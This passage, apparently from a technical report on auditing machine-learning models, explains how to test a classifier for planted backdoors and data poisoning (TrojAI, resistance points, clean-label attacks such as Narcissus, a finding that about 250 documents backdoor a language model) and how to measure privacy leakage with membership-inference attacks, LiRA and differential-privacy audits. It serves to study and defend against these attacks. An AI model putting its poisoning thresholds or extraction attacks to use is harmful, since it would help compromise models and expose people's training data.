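For large language models, the objection is serious. TrojAI's builders could make 2,664 small text models for one of the 2021 rounds, but only 24 models for the language-model round of April 2024, and those 24 took up almost nine times as much storage. They made all their language models by adapting existing ones, since training from scratch was too expensive. An auditor can do the same, but then none of her negative controls is independent of the original model. If somebody tampered with the public model they all started from, every "clean" control could have the same backdoor.

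She could use smaller models from the same family, though detection seems to get harder as models grow, so the results might be too optimistic. She could also use methods that need few examples. One of the most successful in TrojAI trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and looked for unusual differences between them and it. Even a method that runs without controls must be tested on some to show that it works. If she can get only ten clean models, she should use them and report the wider uncertainty. If none of the ten produces a false alarm, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 26%.

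The other objection is that planted backdoors may not resemble real ones. This is harder to answer, because no one has a collection of real attacks to compare them with. The auditor can at least measure how well her detectors find kinds of triggers they weren't tuned on. For example, she can choose the settings without using any tinted models, then test the detectors on those models. If detection drops from 95% to 40%, she knows not to expect much from them on a trigger that nobody thought of.

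The certifier can also estimate how much this doubt matters. Suppose only half of real backdoors resemble the planted ones, and the procedure flags the rest no more often than it flags clean models. A clean scan then cuts the risk from 0.1% to about 0.055%, instead of to 0.01%. The half is arbitrary, but she can try other values and see how much the verdict changes.

### How much poison can the training withstand?

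Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov avoid the need to guess the attacker's trigger by testing the training process instead of the finished model. They ask how much of the data an attacker would have to poison before the model learned a backdoor. Their audit has three steps:

1. They choose a backdoor that is as easy to learn as possible, in which a random pattern covering 5% of the input always goes with the same label.
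2. They add this pattern to a growing share of the training data, from 0.001% to 1%, and train a new model each time, 27 in all.
3. They plot how often the backdoor works against the share of poisoned data. The resistance point is roughly the share at which the success rate is halfway between its lowest and highest values.

They argue that a realistic backdoor would have a smaller or more complicated trigger, which is harder to learn, so its resistance point should be higher. An attacker could use a larger pattern and need less poison, but they call such a backdoor "pointless" because an adversarial patch of that size can fool an ordinary model without any poisoning.

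They then searched for training settings that raise the resistance point without losing much accuracy. The counts in the table are their rounded percentages multiplied by the size of each collection.

| Training data | Original resistance point | After the search | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion items | 0.035% (21 images) | 0.120% (72) | 2.2 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.031% (50 images) | 0.121% (197) | 1.4 |
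| CIFAR-10 | 0.006% (3 images) | 0.032% (16) | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 0.004% (51 images) | 0.010% (128) | 3.3 |
| Pairs of sentences | 0.402% (10 pairs) | 1.566% (39) | 1.3 |

Three pictures out of 50,000 were enough on CIFAR-10, which suggests that an attacker could easily hide the poison in a large collection. The four more realistic backdoors that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried on CIFAR-10 needed more, with resistance points from 0.018% to 0.256%, or about 9 to 128 pictures. The lowest was for a strengthened version of Narcissus, the clean-label attack that got past the detectors of Abad and colleagues. The new settings roughly tripled all four resistance points.

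Greater resistance soon lowers accuracy. Raising the CIFAR-10 resistance point about ninefold reduced accuracy by 15 percentage points, and raising it a hundredfold reduced it by 42. The more resistant settings also did worse on a category with few examples, because a model that learns little from small groups of unusual pictures will also learn little from some legitimate ones. A carmaker should therefore check that a more resistant classifier still recognises rare signs.

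The resistance point is useful because an auditor can compare it with how much data one person could contribute. Suppose the carmaker trains on a million sign images and the resistance point is 0.01%, or 100 images. If the carmaker accepts at most 20 images from any customer, an attacker would need to control the footage from five customers' cars. The carmaker can make this harder by lowering the quota, without knowing anything about the trigger.

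But at the resistance point the backdoor already has about half its maximum effectiveness, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that a model that misbehaves only occasionally can be harmful, so the carmaker's quota should leave a wide margin. The auditor should report the number of images as well as the percentage. In the study of poisoned language models, about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor whatever the size of the training set, so a percentage measured on a small sample could make a large collection look much safer than it is.

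The method also can't show whether anyone has poisoned this particular classifier, and it doesn't cover a supplier or employee who alters the model itself. It complements a scan of the finished model but can't replace one.

### What the auditor can report

Another expert should be able to repeat the audit from the report, given the same access. It should therefore include:

- the attackers and stages that the audit covers, and whether a natural weakness counts as a failure;
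- the exact version of the model, and any records that the carmaker couldn't or wouldn't provide;
- how the auditor built each group of controls, how many there were and how often each planted trigger worked;
- the detectors, with their software versions, settings, running times and the rule for combining them;
- detection rates for each group, the false alarm rate and the uncertainty in both;
- the classifier's own scores beside those of the clean controls, with any recovered trigger and its success rate on new pictures;
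- the resistance point, if she measured it;
- the acceptance criterion, with the date on which she fixed it.

The criterion has to cover the test as well as the classifier. It might require the test to find at least 80% of the backdoors in every group and to flag none of the 60 clean controls. In the example, the test found only 14 of the 20 clean-label backdoors (70%), so it fails for that group. The verdict on clean-label backdoors should then be "inconclusive", even if no detector flagged the carmaker's classifier. Without this third verdict, a carmaker would benefit most from hiring the auditor with the weakest detectors.

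She can report that she found no sign of a backdoor triggered by a patch or tint in this version of the classifier. She can add that the same procedure found all 40 such backdoors she had planted in similar models, with no false alarms on 60 clean ones. These results don't justify saying that the classifier has no backdoor.

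## How is privacy leakage measured, and how do the measurements fail?

Researchers usually measure privacy leakage by attacking a model whose training data they know and counting how often the attack succeeds. But weak tests have made leaky models look private, and badly built benchmarks for language models have suggested leaks that may not exist.

### Four kinds of leakage

Membership inference reveals only whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data, but this can do harm when the dataset is sensitive. If a clinic trains a model only on its HIV patients, membership reveals a diagnosis. Membership inference could also show that the carmaker used a recording after a customer asked it not to.

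In attribute inference, the attacker has part of a record and works out the rest, such as a patient's test result from her age and postcode. The harm is the disclosure of that fact. But a model can also give the right answer because it has learned a general pattern, such as that smokers often have lung disease, in which case it would have been right even if her record had been left out of the training data.

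Reconstruction recovers an approximate copy of a record, such as an image clear enough to show a pedestrian's face. Recovering what a typical stop sign looks like is much less serious, because a typical appearance describes a whole category rather than one customer's clip.

Verbatim extraction is mostly a concern for language models. The attacker enters the opening words of a training text, and the model continues it word for word, perhaps including somebody's phone number. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that the attacker needs a long enough opening and some way to check that the output is genuine.

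The least an attacker can learn about a clip is its membership, meaning whether it was in the training data. An attacker who can extract a clip from a model because the model trained on it also learns that the clip was a member. Researchers therefore tend to test for membership first, although a model can leak membership without leaking anything else.

### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

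The simplest membership attack uses the model's loss, which measures how wrong the model is about a record. For a classifier, the loss is usually −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker guesses that any record with a loss below some threshold was in the training set.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed a flaw in this attack by testing it on a classifier trained on half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The attack correctly identified which half an image came from about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident, it was right only 48% of the time. Most of these images were easy to classify, so they had a low loss whether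 or not the model had trained on them.

Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, corrects for how easy each record is:

1. The attacker trains many comparison models, often called shadow or reference models, on random samples of similar data. Each record is in the training data of half of them.
2. He asks every comparison model for its confidence p in the record's correct label and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, the results roughly follow a bell curve.
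3. He fits one bell curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that didn't.
4. He asks the target model about the record and divides the height of the first curve at that answer by the height of the second.
5. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, he guesses that the record was in the training data.

Suppose the carmaker's classifier is 95% confident about the stop sign half covered in snow. Comparison models are typically 97% confident if they trained on the clip and 40% confident if they didn't. If both bell curves have a standard deviation of 1 on the converted scale, the classifier's answer is about 240 times as likely if it trained on the clip as if it didn't. For a clean, well-lit sign, the typical figures might be 99% and 98.5%. An answer of 99% is then only 1.09 times as likely if the classifier trained on the clip, so the attacker learns almost nothing.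 A loss threshold would rank the clean sign's clip as more likely to be training data, because the classifier is more confident about it.

The results on CIFAR-10 also show why average accuracy is a poor measure:

| Attack | Accuracy | True positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Loss adjusted for each record's difficulty | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Confident guesses on unusual records only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
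| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The most accurate of the three older attacks is the only one that cannot confidently identify anybody. Carlini and colleagues explain this with a hypothetical example of two attacks that are both 50.05% accurate. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about each user. Only the first is useful to an attacker. They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, which shows how many people an attacker could identify while rarely being wrong.

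As with backdoor alarms, the share of accusations that are correct also depends on how common the real cases are. At LiRA's rates, almost 99% of accusations are correct if half of the records the attacker tries were in the training data, but fewer than half are correct if only one in 100 was.

LiRA takes a lot of computing. The CIFAR-10 results needed 256 comparison models, which took about six minutes each to train, or roughly 26 hours in sequence. A version that needs less computing uses only models that didn't train on the record being tested, so the attacker can prepare them before knowing which records to test. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this version lost at most a fifth of the full attack's true positive rate.

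These results complicate the sanity check that Fernández Llorca and colleagues hinted at, which expects a more overfitted model to leak more. On average, LiRA did succeed more when the gap between training and test accuracy was larger. But at low false positive rates, the CIFAR-10 model, with 90% test accuracy, was easier to attack than an ImageNet model with 65%, though both had perfect training accuracy. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of test loss to training loss, and proposes this ratio as a quick indicator of risk. The findings may not conflict, since the earlier comparison was between models trained on different datasets. An auditor who overfits a classifier on purpose for this check should at least keep the dataset the same.

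### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, not of a finished model. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the record makes no difference to what training produces. A larger ε allows a larger difference. The δ term is a small allowance for exceptions, and it has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a carmaker could publish one customer's clip, chosen at random from a million, and still satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001.

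The definition limits every membership attack. Take one clip, and let D include it and D′ leave it out. Let S be all the models for which a given attacker would answer "yes, it trained on this clip". If the carmaker trained on D, the probability of a "yes" is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If it trained on D′, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). Substituting these into the definition gives

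TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With δ = 0.00001 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack's true positive rate can't exceed about 0.27% if ε is 1, or about 5.5% if ε is 4. If ε is 8, the formula gives a limit of 298%, which doesn't constrain attacks at this false positive rate.

An auditor can also use the formula in reverse:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose a developer claims an ε of 2, and an attack has a true positive rate of 8.4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Then ε must be at least ln(84), or about 4.4, and the claim is false unless the measured rates are due to chance. The developer may have made a mistake in the proof or the code. But the formula gives only a lower bound, so if an attack fails, ε may be small or the attack may be weak.

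The two rates in the formula describe one record over many training runs. Measuring them directly requires training the model many times with and without that record, which takes a lot of compute. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes an approach that needs less compute. The tester creates many special records, called canaries, includes some of them in a single training run, and guesses which ones were included. The resulting bound on ε can be looser. According to *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), which presents an improved version, the approach works because many independent canaries can supply enough statistical evidence from one run.

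Developers usually get differential privacy from DP-SGD, a version of the standard training method. At each step, it limits how much any one record can change the model and then adds random noise. Reaching an ε of about 1 takes so much noise that accuracy often drops sharply, so many researchers have looked for defences that seem to stop real attacks but offer no formal guarantee.

### Defences that only looked private

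Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, tested five of these defences and found that earlier evaluations had understated their leakage, typically by a factor of ten. Defenders had used outdated attacks, or attacks that ignored how the defence worked, and had compared their defences with poorly tuned versions of DP-SGD. Some of these mistakes had also appeared in evaluations of the thirteen evasion defences that Tramèr helped break in 2020.

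A third mistake was to average over all the records, which even the improved measure from 2021 does. To show the problem, Aerni and colleagues invented a "name and shame" defence that discloses whether one person's record was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. If the test covers a million records, this disclosure raises the attack's true positive rate by at most one in a million. The defence therefore passes, and a developer can improve the defence's score by testing it on more people.

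Real models also leak more about some training examples than others. The researchers used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure the leakage of each image separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA's true positive rate was about 4% across all images but 99.9% for the most vulnerable one. The most vulnerable images tended to have the wrong label or an odd subject, such as a boat on land.

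Training 20,000 models for every audit is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues used 500 canaries designed to leak as much as the worst real record. They trained 64 models for each defence, all on the same 49,500 ordinary images, and added each canary to the training data of half the models. They attacked each model in turn, using the other 63 for comparison, and counted successes on the canaries only. This gave up to 32,000 guesses, half of them about canaries the model hadn't been trained on, which is enough to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%.

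The default canaries were ordinary images with random wrong labels. A model that has trained on a photo of a cat labelled "truck" may memorise that label, while any other model will predict "cat". Using the 500 most vulnerable real images would have been less effective, with a true positive rate of 63%, because vulnerability drops off quickly after the first few. Canaries also shouldn't resemble each other. If the tester adds 500 images of boats on land, the model learns that boats can be on land and no longer has to memorise any of the images.

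The table compares a standard LiRA test on ordinary images with the paper's own test, which used canaries and, where needed, an attack adapted to the defence. Both columns give the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. SimCLR and MoCo are two versions of one defence.

| Defence | How it is meant to protect records | Standard test | Canary test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Randomises the model's confidence figures | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
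| RelaxLoss | Stops the training loss from falling too far | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | Learns each record's label from models that never saw that record | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| SimCLR | Learns most of what it knows from unlabelled images | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| MoCo | The same, with a different method | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| DFKD | Trains the final model on synthetic images only | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
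| DP-SGD, tuned for privacy | Limits each record's effect and adds noise | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for accuracy | The same, with settings that favour accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| None | | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |

DFKD had the best score of the five defences in the standard test and nearly the worst in the canary test. Wrong labels reached the final model, even though its developers and others had argued that DFKD was private because the synthetic images didn't look like the training images.

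HAMP hides the confidence figures that LiRA relies on, so the researchers showed the model 18 shifted or flipped copies of each image and recorded only whether it labelled each copy correctly. This almost tripled the attack's success on ordinary images. For MoCo, they attacked the part of the model that learns from unlabelled images, which raised the true positive rate from 2.0% to 23.6%. Wrong labels had no effect on that part, so they used 500 unrelated ImageNet pictures as canaries, which raised the rate to 65.0%.

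SELENA shows that a formal guarantee can be too narrow to rule out leakage. Its developers had proved that its first stage reveals nothing about a record to someone who asks only about that record, but the proof doesn't cover questions about similar records. If the training data includes a mislabelled image and a near-copy of it, the wrong label can leak through the model's answers about the copy. With such pairs as canaries, the true positive rate was 52.7% when the near-copy was in the training data about half the time, and 99.7% when it was always there.

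DP-SGD did much better than the other defences at similar accuracy, even though its formal guarantee was worthless at these settings. The version tuned for accuracy had a proven ε above 100 million, but putting the measured rates into the formula gives a lower bound of only about 4.6. Some of this gap may exist because the proof has to cover every possible dataset, including ones far stranger than CIFAR-10. The attack may also have been too weak. Aerni and colleagues knew of no attack on the finished model better adapted to DP-SGD than LiRA, so a new one could narrow DP-SGD's lead.

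Raising DP-SGD's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8% greatly increased the leakage measured by the canary test, whose true positive rate rose from 9.5% to 63.2%. This may be because a model has to memorise some rare examples to recognise similar ones later. If so, a carmaker that wants its classifier to recognise rare signs may have to accept more leakage for the customers who filmed them.

The study used only CIFAR-10, which is enough to show that the earlier tests were misleading but not to rank these defences for traffic signs or medical records. Some of the most vulnerable real images in CIFAR-10 were themselves mislabelled, which answers the objection a developer could raise that no customer's clip is as strange as a mislabelled canary. But *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) argues that canaries closer to the private data may do more to reassure users that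 data like theirs is safe. The choice of canary depends on whether the test is meant to protect the most exposed customer or describe the risk to a typical one, and anyone who reports only one figure should state which purpose it serves.

### Success without looking at the model

For large language models, the main problem has been finding records that the model didn't train on. Most developers don't hold back a random part of their data or even say what they used. Researchers have therefore collected likely training texts, such as old Wikipedia articles, and compared them with texts published after the model was trained. An attack that only tells old texts from new ones will seem to detect which texts were in the training data.

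The carmaker's auditor could make the same mistake. If the training clips are from summer and her comparison clips are from winter, the classifier will be less confident about the winter clips because of the snow. The attack will appear to work even if the classifier has memorised nothing.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined eight published benchmarks, seven for language models and one for image generators. On each benchmark, a "blind" classifier built for it beat the best published attack using only the texts or captions, without querying the model.

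| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
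| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

As in the tests of backdoor detectors, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

WikiMIA compares Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 with pages about events from 2023 onwards. Checking whether a page mentions any date from 2023 or later had a true positive rate of 52.3%, higher than that of the best attack. A classifier based on which words appear in the text did better still. For the arXiv benchmark that covers all earlier months, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was in the training data if it cited only work from before 2022. This identified 10.6% of the training papers with no false positives.

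Matching the dates doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Gutenberg benchmark used only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the training and non-training books were added to the Project Gutenberg website at different times. Between those times, the site changed some of its links from ".htm" to ".html", and the blind classifier could use such differences to tell the groups apart. With all formatting ignored, it still had a true positive rate of 16.6% at a 1% false positive rate. In LAION-MI, foreign captions were translated into English to get comparable non-training data. The original English captions contained a few stray Russian letters and unusual spaces, which the translation software almost never produced.

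Some of these results are stronger than others. In three rows, the blind classifier beat the published attack by less than one percentage point. Duan and colleagues built the two "Temporal" benchmarks to demonstrate the problem with dates, so those results don't show researchers being misled. For BookMIA, the blind classifier's AUC dropped to 0.803, below the published attack's 0.880, when no author appeared in both its training and test data.

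If the blind classifier wins, the benchmark can't show whether the attack learned anything from the model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a more direct test. Researchers replaced the training texts in a Wikipedia benchmark with texts that the model had never seen, so there was no membership to detect, but the attacks still had an AUC of 0.7.

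Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers divided the data at random before training. Otherwise, the tester should compare every attack with a strong blind classifier. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a variation of this comparison for models that work with tables of data. The tester runs the same test on a second model that trained on entirely different data. Any success on the second model must come from differences between the two groups of records, so only the extra success on the target model counts as leakage.

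### Stronger attacks on language models

Most of the attacks stopped working once researchers used a random split. Duan and colleagues tried five of them on Pythia, a family of language models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public text collection with an official test set that was excluded from training. No attack had an AUC above 0.6 on any category of text except computer code from GitHub. On the Pile as a whole, the best AUC against the largest model was 0.558.

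Duan and colleagues give two reasons. Developers train these models on huge collections of text and usually show them each text only about once, so the models have little chance to memorise it. Training texts are also hard to distinguish from other texts because the two overlap. In the average Wikipedia article from the test set, 32.5% of the seven-token sequences also appeared in the training data. For GitHub, the figure was 76.9%.

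They also changed a few words in some of the training texts, and the attacks confidently classified the altered versions as unseen. This is a problem for a privacy audit because, if a model has learned somebody's address, it matters little to that person whether the attacker has the exact wording of the source document.

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) mentions the objection that this test deliberately minimises the differences between training texts and other texts. The objection seems weak because, in the usual definition of membership inference, both groups come from the same source. Otherwise, an attacker could tell them apart without using the model.

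A better objection is that the five attacks were weak. Most judged how difficult a text is by shortcuts, such as how well it compresses, and none trained comparison models as LiRA does. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues therefore trained more than 4,000 models to find out what LiRA could do, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They used 128 comparison models for each attack and trained each model on a random half of a large collection of web text.

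With each text shown once and the amount of text matched to the size of the model, LiRA clearly beat guessing but never reached an AUC of 0.7:

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Increasing the number of comparison models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so adding more would probably not have helped much. Earlier attacks therefore had weak results partly because they were poor and partly because models trained this way don't leak membership very strongly on average.

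Longer texts and those used late in training tended to be more vulnerable than the average. Repetition also made texts much more vulnerable. Training a 44-million-parameter model on half the texts twice, instead of all of them once, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model, ten passes through the data raised it from 0.573 to 0.797. An auditor should therefore worry more than the one-pass figures suggest about a model that a hospital has fine-tuned on a few thousand patient letters, perhaps in several passes.

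The results may not hold for current commercial models, which have far more than a billion parameters. They rise and fall across the table with no smooth trend to extrapolate from, which Hayes and colleagues hadn't expected. Hayes and colleagues also found that LiRA's classification of a given text could change depending on the order in which the model saw the training data.

Work from 2026 has focused on fairer tests and attacks that need fewer resources. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses models whose developers saved copies during training. If the developer shuffled the data first, the texts used before a copy was saved and those used afterwards come from the same source, so they form a fair comparison. The paper tests about six attacks this way on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The tester has to choose the earlier texts with some care, because Duan and colleagues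 found that attacks do noticeably better on texts a model has just seen. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compares 15 attacks on a benchmark designed to remove such confusions, and adds a second version with a deliberate mismatch to measure how much the mismatch distorts the results.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) still describes most methods as close to chance when both groups of texts come from the same source. It studies attackers who also have a comparison model, and argues that the strength of their attacks depends on how closely that model resembles the target model trained without the text. An outsider can only approximate such a model, but a developer who has kept the data and training settings could train one for an auditor. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid training altogether, because LiRA's comparison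 models take so much compute to train.

Even a strong membership attack doesn't show whether a language model will repeat its training data. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that the LiRA attack most confidently identified as training data for their 140-million-parameter model, of which 713 were training texts. They measured how likely the model was to continue each one correctly for 50 tokens after seeing the first 50. Even for the training text that was easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the continuation. An auditor who is worried that a model will output phone numbers from its training data therefore has to test for that directly.

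## What would a privacy test protocol need?

An auditor testing for privacy leakage has an advantage over one looking for backdoors. If she arrives before training, she can randomly choose which records the model trains on and later check whether an attack can identify them. If she arrives afterwards, she depends on the records the developer will share and can conclude less. In the table, "inference" marks a step that follows from published results but that the researchers don't propose for outside audits.

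| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. State whose data is at risk and what the attacker can see | Standard practice in security research |
| 2. Choose at random which records the model trains on | Standard practice in tests of differential privacy |
| 3. Fit the attack to the model and its defences | Advice from Aerni and colleagues |
| 4. Report the most exposed records as well as the average | The same advice for the most exposed records; reporting both is inference |
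| 5. Check that the test itself works | One published check; three are inference from published experiments |
| 6. Put confidence limits on the result | Standard practice in tests of differential privacy |
| 7. Match the conclusion to the access | Inference |

### Whose data, and who is looking?

If the carmaker makes a privacy promise about customers, the auditor should add or remove all of a customer's clips together. A customer who passes the same stop sign every day may have contributed 20 clips to the training data. If the carmaker counts each clip as a record, an ε of 1 limits the effect of one clip. Even with δ at zero, the guarantee for all 20 together can be as weak as an ε of 20, which provides almost no protection. Pedestrians are harder to protect because the same person may appear in footage from several cars.

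The auditor should also state whether the attacker sees only labels, the confidence scores or the weights. Privacy researchers use "white-box" more strictly than most. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023), a white-box attacker sees the weights at every step of training, and one who sees only the final weights counts as black-box. Some tests also let the attacker choose a record's gradient, the direction in which it pushes the model. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) warns that results from such tests may not carry over to real settings, where nobody can do this.

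### Tossing coins before training

The auditor picks some records and tosses a coin for each, including the record in the model's training data if the coin lands heads and leaving it out otherwise. The two groups then differ only by chance, so an attack that can tell them apart must be getting its information from the model.

A test set that the developer already has may not be a safe substitute. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) examined iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Classifiers that never queried a trained model could separate the training set from one of the test sets with an AUC of up to 0.847, even though both sets came from the same camera locations. This was partly because the sets differed in their mix of labels and in how far the animals were from the camera.

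The same collection contains bursts of nearly identical frames, which can hide a leak. If the model trains on one frame and the auditor holds out the next, the model may respond similarly to both. The audit then finds little leakage even if the model has memorised the scene. Footage from cars has the same problem, so the auditor should randomly assign whole drives to be trained on or held out or, better, assign all of a customer's footage together.

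The carmaker shouldn't get the held-out records. Cebere and colleagues point out that a developer who knows which records the auditor will use can weaken the signal by training on all of them or on similar ones. An auditor who brings her own canaries can flip a coin for each one and hand over only those that get heads.

Canaries with wrong labels are a good default for a classifier, but the carmaker may not want mislabelled stop signs in a model that will go on the road. The auditor can instead put them in a second training run with the same settings. Her result then describes the training procedure, and it applies to the model in the cars only if the carmaker trained both models the same way.

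### Attacks and pass marks

LiRA is a sensible starting point for the sign classifier. It compares the model's answer with those of models trained with and without the record. If the carmaker hides the confidence scores or trains partly on unlabelled images, the auditor has to change both the attack and the canaries.

The auditor also needs enough guesses. To measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, the number of models times the number of canaries must be well above 1,000. One model with 500 canaries yields only about 250 guesses about records it didn't train on, so a single mistake gives a false positive rate of 0.4%.

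The auditor should report the attack's success separately for ordinary clips and canaries, and perhaps also for rare signs. A regulator can use the ordinary-clip figure to estimate how many customers an attacker could identify, and the canary figure to judge the risk to the most exposed customer.

The acceptance criterion might allow a true positive rate of at most 5% on the canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and the certifier would have to choose real ones. As in a backdoor audit, the result of a weak test should be "inconclusive" instead of a pass.

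### Four checks on the test

The auditor first trains a classifier to separate the two groups of clips without using the audited model. The classifier should do no better than chance. With 500 clips in each group, random guessing would give an AUC between about 0.46 and 0.54 in 95% of cases. Cebere and colleagues recommend reporting what an attacker could infer from the records alone, and Das and colleagues used the same idea to expose faulty benchmarks. The auditor should try several kinds of classifier, because a weak one may miss a difference that the attack then exploits.

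For the second check, she overfits a copy of the model on purpose, using the same data, and repeats the attack, which should succeed more often. A language-model experiment by Cebere and colleagues supports this. They measured leakage with a number called μ. Guessing whether a record was in the training data is then at least as hard as guessing which of two bell curves a number came from, where both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are μ apart. A μ of zero means no leakage. As they kept fine-tuning a small model on the same Wikipedia text, its predictions on new text got worse, and their most cautious lower bound on μ rose:

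| Passes through the data | Lower bound on μ |
|---|---|
| 37 | 0.172 |
| 75 | 0.498 |
| 150 | 0.670 |

If an auditor sees no such rise, her attack is probably too weak to support a pass.

Third, she runs the whole attack on a model that trained on none of the records in question. The attack should find no signal. This check can catch mistakes that the first one misses, such as a program that leaks the list of coin tosses to the attack.

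The last check uses a case in which the auditor already knows ε. If she works at 95% confidence, her measured lower bound should exceed the known value by chance in at most one test in 20. Cebere and colleagues ran a similar check by adding noise to a simple sum, so they knew the true μ was 2/3. When they made the two groups of records easier to tell apart without changing the noise, an uncorrected audit eventually gave a "lower bound" above 2/3.

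The auditor can first test her statistics on simulated guesses, without training a model. An ε of 4 allows at most 98.2% correct guesses on average, and Steinke and colleagues calculated that 10,000 guesses with this success rate give a lower bound of 3.87. If the auditor's program returns 4.5 or 1.2 for the same input, it contains a mistake. Training a model with DP-SGD is a less reliable way to get a known ε, because the training code may also contain an error.

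### One record and 2,000 models

Suppose the carmaker claims its training procedure has an ε of 1. The auditor picks one clip and trains 1,000 models with it and 1,000 without it. Her attack flags 60 models in the first group and one in the second, so the true positive rate is 6% and the false positive rate is 0.1%. Assuming δ is zero, the estimate of ε is ln(60), or about 4.1.

But the false positive rate depends on a single model, and the auditor might easily have seen none or three. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, deal with this by using Clopper–Pearson intervals, which give the range of true rates that is compatible with each count. At 95% confidence, the true positive rate could be as low as 4.61% and the false positive rate as high as 0.556%. Each of these limits has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 95% confidence.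 They give

ε ≥ ln(4.61 / 0.556) ≈ 2.1

The result refutes the carmaker's claim of 1. It wouldn't refute a claim of 3, even though the best estimate is above 4. Assuming the attack still flags 60 in the first group, the next table shows how much the bound depends on one or two models.

| Models wrongly flagged, out of 1,000 | Highest plausible false positive rate | Supported ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37% | 2.5 |
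| 1 | 0.56% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.72% | 1.9 |

With ten times as many models and the same two rates, the bound would rise to about 3.4. Before she starts, the auditor can also calculate the highest bound the experiment could give. Even a perfect attack, with 1,000 correct flags and no false ones, would support an ε of only about 5.6. If the carmaker claims an ε of 8, she can't refute the claim with this experiment and shouldn't present the result as support for it.

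The auditor must not use the models she counts in the final result to choose the record or set the attack's threshold. Tramèr and colleagues trained 26,000 models to pick a vulnerable record and another 2,000 to set the threshold, and left all of them out of the count.

If each model took 170 minutes to train, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's small ImageNet network did, the 2,000 models in this example would take about 236 days on one graphics processor. Training that many large language models would require an impractical amount of computation.

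### Getting a bound from one training run

Steinke and colleagues replace the many models with many canaries in a single model:

1. The auditor prepares a set of canaries and tosses a coin for each. The ordinary training data stays in whatever happens.
2. The developer trains one model on the ordinary data and the canaries whose coins landed heads.
3. The auditor gives every canary a score, such as how far training reduced the model's loss on it.
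4. She guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about those in between.
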